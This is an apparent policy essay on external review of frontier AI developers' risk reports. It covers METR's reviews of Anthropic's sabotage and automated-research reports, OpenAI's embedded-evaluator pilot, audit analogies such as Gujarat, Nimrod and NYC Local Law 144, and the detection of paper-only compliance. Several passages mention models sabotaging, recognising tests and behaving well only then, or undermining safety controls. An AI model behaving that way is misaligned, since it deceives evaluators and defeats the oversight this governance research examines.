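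The condition about redactions makes some sense, since outsiders can check a report themselves if they can read all of it. But Anthropic can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting it. In February 2026 it summarised the results of a staff survey without printing the questions. No redaction marked the omission, so that part of the report would count as fully open under a rule based only on redactions. METR found the survey's worst flaw by reading the questions, which Anthropic had sent it privately.

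It is also unclear whether the first situation has now arisen. Anthropic based its November declaration about automated AI research on forecasts rather than any current model, so the company could interpret its policy either way.

The trust has been able to demand a review since April 2026, but seems never to have done so. When the August report came out, thezvi observed that the trust hadn't demanded a review of it, and thought it should at least demand one next time. METR reviewed part of that report anyway, by agreement with Anthropic.

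### What METR disputed and what changed

The series of reviews began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and sent METR an unredacted draft on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions about it.

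METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists its disagreements with Anthropic one by one. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR replied that they could also arise in other stages of training. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which abilities a model would need for sabotage, in a form that tests could refute. Anthropic revised the draft by 3 March, and METR then withdrew both objections and six minor ones.

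METR kept its main objection, which was that a model might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave well only during them. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from its testers. METR said it was "uncertain" about that claim but agreed that the overall risk was very low, though not negligible. The review also revealed that an automated search for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that some of Anthropic's tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems.

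The next review, in May, discussed the staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Employees who put the chance at 1 per cent therefore had to give the same answer as those who put it at 45 per cent.

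Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five but not the others, which could push the results in only one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Four of the five ended up giving answers below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

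METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

External review improved Anthropic's arguments and exposed a miscount that an ordinary reader would have struggled to find. It didn't reverse either conclusion, and METR records no change in how Anthropic used the model. That may be because the conclusions were right. These reviews can't show what would happen if METR thought a model too dangerous to use.

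### Who picks and who pays

The best evidence on external review comes from factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, a court there ordered certain polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan spent two years testing a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in 2013.

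Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians returned to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

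Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly on plants they were assigned than on plants that had hired them. This suggests that the dishonest reporting depended more on who employed the auditors than on which firms did the audits. But the researchers changed several things together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fund or the repeated measurements.

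The repeated measurements would also be harder to copy in AI, because much of a Risk Report is judgement rather than something a technician can measure again, like smoke. Still, a second reviewer could rerun some of the tests or reread some of the conversations that staff had cleared. If five of all the checks were false and she repeated a random fifth of them, she would have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching at least one false check. If only one were false, her chance would be 20 per cent, and in AI that check might be the important one.

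A reviewing organisation needs the trust's approval and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its revenue and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The policy leaves open who pays for the review. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, while nonprofits would use their own money.

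Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's fees. But the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture presumably wants that business to grow. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate an AI company while doing other significant business with it. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice even if its staff do excellent work.

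A nonprofit reviewer that takes no fee can still lose its access. If METR published a review that infuriated Anthropic, Anthropic could invite a gentler reviewer next time unless the trust noticed and refused. A regulator could remove most of the pressure to be lenient by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning reviewers at random from an approved list, as in Gujarat. Even with only five or six credible organisations on the list, developers couldn't choose their own reviewers.

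### What the reviewer gets to see

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

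Most of the data had left Facebook in 2014, so PwC's assessment could hardly have prevented the leak. But Facebook learned of the leak during the period the assessment covered, and PwC still found nothing seriously wrong. The assessment tested whether the controls Facebook had described were operating, and it relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order. Under the order, the assessor may not rely mainly on the managers' word, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

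This is a reason not to rely heavily on the trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers. The FTC had the same power over Facebook's assessor, backed by law. Approval keeps out obviously unsuitable reviewers, but it doesn't give suitable ones access to anything the company chooses not to show them.

METR saw more than PwC seems to have, because it could question Anthropic's staff and read some of the underlying material. But it still had to know what to ask for. Embedded evaluators try to fix this by working inside the company for weeks or months, so they can come across problems that nobody thought to mention. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access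 and would publish its findings.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception, under terms set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

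Apollo's access falls well short of an employee's. It covers agreed claims, models and periods, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

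OpenAI may not think to put an employee with doubts about a model on the list, and she may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A duty to allow review therefore needs to come with a right for employees to approach the reviewer in private.

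Companies have real security reasons to limit external reviewers, since a reviewer who holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to have reviewers work on the company's own secure computers, as OpenAI plans, but a weak reason for the company to choose whom they may talk to.

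### Before the decision or after it

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before outside reviewers see it. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Suppose the two executives approve and publish a report on 1 September, with information up to 2 August. The reviewers might get it on 8 September and comment on 8 October, when the information is 67 days old and the company has already acted on it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later.

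Even 30 days may be optimistic. METR began its official review of just one section of one report, the section on automated research, on 6 March 2026 and published nine weeks later, on 8 May.

A late review has better evidence. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. But Anthropic got that evidence by running the risk that the review was meant to assess. If METR had reviewed the same survey before release, it would probably have had to conclude that Anthropic hadn't made its case.

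Reviewing a finished model just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. The Anthropic and OpenAI models that most need external review may be ones that only staff use. An embedded team can at least start before the company has made any decisions, although neither company has promised to wait for its findings.

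### What the reviewer may publish

When METR reviewed the two Opus 4.6 reports, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the reviews. It didn't use the veto, and its only redaction was to have one minor point reworded. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was working on a review. This was a useful safeguard, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wanted Anthropic's control over future reviews limited to redactions. Under version 3.4, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

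Apollo's terms with OpenAI are more complicated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as explaining that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

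Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and if the logs were outside Apollo's agreed scope, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something that mattered. That is much better than silence, since readers can draw their own conclusions from a string of refusals, but a regulator would find it hard to act on.

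METR tried another arrangement in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a short statement that no undisclosed redaction mattered to its conclusions. A law could require every reviewer to make such a statement, which would not burden a company unless it had hidden something important.

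### Pledges and laws

On 29 September 2026, several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Illinois and California have pursued external review through legislation. The California entries below describe the two bills as their sponsors wrote them in 2025.

| Pledge or law | What it asks for | Position in November 2026 |
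|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's September pledge | Access close to an employee's for outside evaluators | METR started in October; Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio |
| OpenAI's September pledge | The same | A pilot with four organisations and narrower access |
| White House accord | An independent outside auditor or evaluator for each signatory | Signed; no legal force |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Annual outside audits of large developers | Audits start in 2028 |
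| California Senate Bill 813 | Private bodies approved by the state certify developers, which then gain a defence in some lawsuits | Not in operation |
| California Assembly Bill 1405 | AI auditors enrol with the state, and people can report auditors for misconduct | Not in operation |

The accord requires much less than the pledges do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its pilot supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, finds that plausible and is glad the pilot exists, but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention.

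Illinois's is the only one of the three legislative schemes that would require regular audits. An annual audit is slow for this field, since Anthropic publishes two to four Risk Reports a year and could retire a model before an auditor reviewed it. Annual audits would suit questions about the company, such as whether it has kept its monitoring switched on, better than questions about one model.

Senate Bill 813 would encourage developers to seek review voluntarily by giving certified developers more protection in court. But developers would also have a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, and certifiers that depend on fees would have a reason to lower their standards. The state would have to withdraw its approval from lax certifiers, which is difficult when the harm they should have prevented is rare. Assembly Bill 1405 wouldn't require anyone to commission an audit, but its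 register could give the state a record of which auditors people complain about.

### Are there enough reviewers?

Anthropic says it keeps the conditions for compulsory review narrow because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. The field is small, and Anthropic's rules shrink the pool further, because nobody involved in a review may have a close relative, partner or housemate at the company. Those rules are right, but they will exclude some of the best-informed people.

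Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks even the present arrangements are inadequate. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whereas a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and could not read them all.

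GovAI suggests that Anthropic could help address the shortage of reviewers by committing to work with them, since this would be a credible sign of demand and give people a reason to set up review organisations. A fixed legal duty would be a stronger sign, because founders could hire and train staff without worrying that their only customers might lose interest.

A rough estimate suggests that the staff and money needed for external review are manageable. If each of the twelve companies with a safety framework published two reports a year, and each review took six people three months, the 24 reviews would be a year's full-time work for 36 people. At $400,000 per person per year, they would cost $14.4 million, about a fifth of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026 after six months of fundraising. Keeping six people permanently inside each company would take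 72 people and about $29 million a year. Krell would want several times as many people, which companies of this size could still afford.

Qualified reviewers are harder to find than funding, since many people who can evaluate a frontier model could earn more by building one. A law could start with a narrow requirement, for example to review the two or three claims on which a report most depends, and widen it each year. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, so reviewing organizations have some time to recruit.

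But Gujarat had a fixed audit duty for more than a decade before the experiment, and it had no shortage of auditors. Plants wanted to buy reports that put them just under the limit, so the duty created demand for auditors who would write them. GovAI's reply is correct but incomplete, because a duty to get reviewed produces good reviewers only if someone other than the developer chooses them and checks their work.

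### When the reviewer disagrees

Version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to act on an adverse review, or even to reply to it. The review would still cause Anthropic some embarrassment, and employees, journalists and the trust could use it against the company. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

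Giving the reviewer a veto would solve that problem and create others. Developers would fight much harder over who gets appointed, as American governments have fought over the seats on the EPA's advisory committee. A reviewer whose objection would stop an expensive product might also hesitate to object, for the same reason that Karnofsky thinks companies hesitate to declare that a threshold has been crossed. And she would bear none of the losses from blocking a harmless model.

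A middle course is to make the consequence depend on how serious the objection is. METR already grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, where critical means that METR firmly disagrees with the report's main conclusion. A rule could require the developer to answer every significant objection publicly within a month. After a critical objection, the trustees or a regulator could take over the decision, and the stricter safeguards would apply until they decided.

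METR found no critical issues in either review of Opus 4.6. But in May it wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it. If the review had come before release, this rule could have delayed the model while Anthropic ran a better survey, which might have taken a few weeks. If a grade could delay a release, the company would naturally argue about it. METR's habit of publishing both its original and its updated review would help, because readers could see which objections it had dropped and why.

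In the Gujarat experiment, the state regulator could also punish plants for what the audits found. It could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off, though it mostly saved these measures for extreme cases. The fall in pollution came largely from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. Without these powers, the auditors might still have become more truthful, but the plants would have had little reason to clean up.

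## How compliance on paper arises and how to detect it

A developer can evaluate every model, publish its reasons and pay for an outside review without changing any of its decisions. This compliance on paper doesn't require fraud, because people can carry out each step in good faith even when no decision depends on the result.

### From a vague duty to an accepted form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded after Congress banned workplace discrimination in 1964. The law didn't define discrimination precisely or tell employers how to avoid it. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, Edelman found that many had created visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. She called these structures symbolic because they showed respect for the law, whether or not they changed how managers hired and promoted people.

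Personnel managers and lawyers then recommended the same structures to one employer after another, until a firm without them looked negligent. In 2011 Edelman and her colleagues reported, from a study of 1,024 federal court opinions, that judges had increasingly treated these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus helped to define what the law required of them.

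In 2003, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec gave a more cynical account of what she called "cosmetic compliance". Since 1991, American sentencing guidelines have let judges reduce a company's fine if it has an effective compliance programme. But a judge can see a programme much more easily than its effects. Suppose a programme that prevents misconduct costs a company $10 million a year in lost business, and one that merely looks good costs $1 million. If both earn the same reduction, the company has little reason to pay for the better one.

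AI safety already has most of the conditions for compliance on paper. Duties such as "make a strong argument that risk is contained" are vague, and developers wrote their frameworks before California and New York required them. An official who wants to know what a good framework looks like will naturally consult the existing ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2002, Britain made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. A safety case is a written argument that something is safe to use. The requirement covered the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

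Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot duct. The design flaws responsible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so anyone preparing the safety case had a good chance to find them. The manufacturer BAE Systems, a team at the Ministry of Defence and the consultancy QinetiQ worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and he found that each step of that work had failed.

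| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer assesses every hazard | BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified"; the duct was in both groups |
| The manufacturer hands over its work | BAE gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained |
| An independent adviser checks the work | QinetiQ approved it without reading any of BAE's reports |
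| The ministry assesses the remaining hazards | Its team rated the fire risk from the duct "Tolerable" |

Haddon-Cave thought that proper work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Once everyone was sure of the conclusion, preparing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Even when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, the people responsible didn't take the warning seriously enough.

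Thirty years of flying was real evidence about the aircraft, as months of uneventful public use are about an AI model, but it revealed little about the risk from a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot surface. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a model is safe because it has behaved well in ordinary use, when it has never had the opportunity to do something catastrophic.

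Someone who checked only whether the documents existed would have found a safety case, an independent adviser and the necessary signatures. A more careful check of the procedure would have found that QinetiQ's approval broke the regulations and that the ministry's team hadn't followed its own safety plan. The simplest and most useful check would have been to count the open hazards and ask why there were so many, which didn't require understanding fuel systems.

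In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and "audits of process only". He had recommended that the ministry write them in-house and call them "risk cases", a name that would at least remind the writers to look for danger. Writing in-house means that the people who know the system best have to think about how it could fail, and Anthropic already drafts its Risk Reports this way.

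One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, because inquiries happen only after accidents. But Sujan et al. (2016) note that earlier studies had found little evidence that safety cases work well as a tool for regulators. This gap in the evidence matters because OpenAI hopes that developers will eventually write safety cases for AI training.

### A hiring law with few visible audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The law took effect in July 2023. An auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men advance but only 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies usually treat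 a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city set no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

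The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool does so. Two employers using identical software could reach opposite conclusions because their managers gave the score different weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

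Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study thought that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor ratio had a reason to hide it, since a plaintiff could use the audit in a federal discrimination case. Failing to publish could cost at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city enforced the law.

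One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law had changed that employer's conduct, but there was no audit for the students to find. Counting documents can therefore understate a law's effect as well as overstate it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. They also showed that missing data could hide a poor result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.84. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and four of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the rate for women would be 46 out of 140, and the ratio would fall to about 0.66.

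DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a business blog. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

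An AI law could repeat two of the mistakes in Local Law 144. If it lets developers decide whether a review duty applies to them, it should also require them to publish that decision and their reasons, so that a missing review at least has an explanation. If an honest report creates more legal risk than a missing one, the penalty for not publishing has to be large enough to outweigh the difference.

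### Scoring what developers have written

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent for version 2.2 of its policy. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. The paper also calculated the score a developer would get by copying the best existing framework on each criterion.

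| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap is largest for governance, which covers committees, risk officers and audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can take these from older industries, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to analyse some of the risks from AI. Edelman's work suggests a less comfortable reason to expect progress on governance first, which is that it can be quick and visible. Outsiders see a risk committee as soon as a company announces it, but a good estimate of the risk may take years.

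The researchers scored only what each developer promised in its framework, so a developer could raise its score considerably without changing its conduct. They acknowledge this, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's tests even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. A score can also be too low, since a company may do more than it writes down.

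The low scores therefore show that outsiders would have trouble proving that developers' compliance is genuine, but they don't prove that developers comply only on paper. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for saying how much risk it would accept, so almost any release could be consistent with its framework. The researchers also disclose a possible bias in the rating, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, a company that came third.

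### What a check of procedure can find

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside check of the company's main procedural commitments about once a year. Such a check could catch shortfalls like those Anthropic found in its own testing in 2024.

| Shortfall in 2024 | Could an outside check of procedure find it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluations finished three days late | Yes, with a calendar |
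| Staff replaced the named test tasks without amending the policy | Probably, but Anthropic considered the policy ambiguous |
| Some tests omitted basic ways of improving a model's performance | Only if the reviewer knew how to test models |
| Tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin | Yes, though not whether any test could have shown it |

The delay was the easiest shortfall to find and probably the least important, because Anthropic says the extra days improved the tests. A company that wanted a perfect compliance record would have run worse tests to finish on time.

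Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and decided that its policy needed more flexibility. The new version relaxed or dropped the rules behind three of them, so those three would no longer have counted as shortfalls even if Anthropic had kept testing the same way. The number of shortfalls may therefore fall only because the rules have loosened, so a reviewer should also judge each year's conduct by the previous year's rules.

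The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report would probably have passed such a check, because the company drafted, reviewed, approved and published the report as its policy required. METR found the flaw by reading the survey questions. The check would still find an overdue report or a missing approval, which matters because a company that can skip steps unnoticed will skip more of them when it is busy.

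Employees can find problems that no document records. For example, someone who attended a meeting may know that management had already decided to release a model before anyone wrote the report. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one recipient is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. The board gets a summary every quarter. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

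The annual check would be more useful if the reviewer also traced a few decisions from beginning to end. She could choose three releases at random, read the messages and drafts, and ask the people involved what would have happened if the evaluation had gone badly. If nobody can describe a result that would have delayed the release, the evaluation probably made no difference. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the outcome of its annual check, so outsiders may not learn whether it found anything.

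### Procedures that changed behaviour

Planning laws sometimes work. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories, some in 14 states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Factories subject to these laws cut their reported releases by about 30 per cent more than comparable ones elsewhere, even though the laws generally didn't specify how much to cut.

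The difference disappeared after about six years. Perhaps managers made the cheap improvements that planning revealed, then kept planning without changing much. The factories also reported the figures themselves, and could stop reporting a chemical once they used less than a set amount of it. In a later study, Bennear estimated that this rule could explain up to 40 per cent of the apparent fall in Massachusetts. Some of the benefit may therefore have been only on paper, but probably not all of it.

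The record of food safety plans is also encouraging but harder to interpret. Before American poultry plants had to write the plans described by Coglianese and Lazer, a government survey found salmonella on about 20 per cent of chicken carcasses. In official tests in 2002, the figure was about 11 per cent. But the Department of Agriculture had introduced salmonella limits together with the plans, so either could have caused the improvement. The survey and the tests also chose their samples differently.

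Salmonella then rose again, to about 16 per cent in 2005, although every plant still had to have a plan. In 2001 an appeals court had weakened the limits by ruling that the department couldn't close a beef plant just because its meat failed the salmonella test. The department announced closer testing in 2006. In 2008 it began to name chicken plants with poor results, and the figure fell to about 7 per cent that year. This suggests that a plan works better when someone outside the plant measures the result, though it doesn't prove that publicity worked.

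Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. Their 2010 study covered American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some sites had reported their own violations to the EPA under a programme that offered lower penalties to companies that looked for and corrected them. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had joined without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record were less likely to follow through.

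Most AI developers also volunteered to police themselves, which is a good sign according to Short and Toffel's findings. But regulators don't yet watch them closely, and self-policing would be least likely to improve companies with poor records. An entrenched procedure therefore needs inspectors, especially at developers that are reluctant to accept them.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found similar evidence in Edelman's own field in a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces. Training managers about bias did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular staff or a committee responsible for progress had a larger effect. Either measure can make an employer look committed to diversity, but only the second makes someone answerable for the results.

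### Companies game thresholds too

Thresholds can be evaded too, so it would be unfair to compare a procedure followed only on paper with a threshold that everyone obeys. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official test and reduce emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, a precise and legally binding threshold that Volkswagen evaded for years.

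A threshold for AI may be even easier to evade if the developer does the measuring. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined earlier versions of five developers' frameworks and inserted words they thought were missing. Where Google DeepMind promised protections for models "reaching" a dangerous level, they added "assessed as". In practice, a model that crosses a threshold triggers no safeguards unless the company notices and admits it. A strict threshold also discourages such admissions, as Karnofsky argued.

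The fair question is which kind of gaming outsiders can detect more easily.

| Kind of gaming | What gives it away | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required report | The report is missing | Anyone |
| Misstating a result that others can measure | A repeated test gives a different result | Outside testers |
| Rewording a threshold | The old and new wording differ | Anyone, but not the motive |
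| Judging a model to be below a vague threshold | The private evidence doesn't support the judgement | Reviewers and staff |
| Carrying out every step without considering the result | Decisions never change | Staff at once, outsiders only after many decisions |

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's trick by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They could do this because the limit was a number and anyone could buy the car. Similarly, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for cyberattack abilities. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them, and that in August xAI published a final framework without them. The company may have had a good reason for removing them, but outsiders could notice the problem only because the draft was specific.

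Measurable thresholds have an advantage that people who argue for procedures tend to overlook. A false claim about a number can be disproved, but a company that holds a pointless meeting to satisfy a procedure hasn't claimed anything false. To disprove the number, outsiders must be able to repeat the test, which they can often do with a released model but not with one that only the developer's staff use. They also couldn't have checked for themselves whether Anthropic's research had doubled its pace, because METR needed private data to estimate that.

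A framework can use thresholds to expose abuse of decision procedures, and vice versa. Developers could publish a few measurable thresholds for released models, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Some test questions would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers. For risks that only insiders can measure, reviewers would need access to the evidence. Outsiders or reviewers could then check a company's claim that its model was just below a threshold.

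### Looking for real effects

The most convincing sign that a procedure works is a decision that would have been different without it. Developers can produce weaker signs with little effort, so each of those needs some checking.

| Sign of a real effect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| The developer delays or changes a release | The model may not have been ready anyway |
| An evaluator or reviewer reports a serious problem | The developer may do nothing about it |
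| The developer changes its safeguards after a review | It may have planned the change already |
| The developer changes its report after a review | The report may improve while the model's use stays the same |

Dated records help with the first and third of these. If a developer planned on 1 May to release a model without restrictions on 15 May, then restricted it after an evaluation on 8 May, the evaluation probably mattered. By this standard, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are good evidence that its evaluation had an effect. METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to correct its arguments, but this is weaker evidence because METR recorded no change in how Anthropic used the model.

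If a developer has never delayed or changed a release, a short record doesn't prove that its decision procedure is empty. Suppose a sound procedure would alter 10 per cent of release decisions. The chance that it leaves twelve releases in a row unaltered is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. The chance falls below 5 per cent only after 29 releases, when it is about 4.7 per cent.

| Share of decisions a sound procedure would alter | Chance of twelve unaltered releases in a row | Releases needed for the chance to fall below 5% |
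|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 11 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 2% | 78% | 149 |

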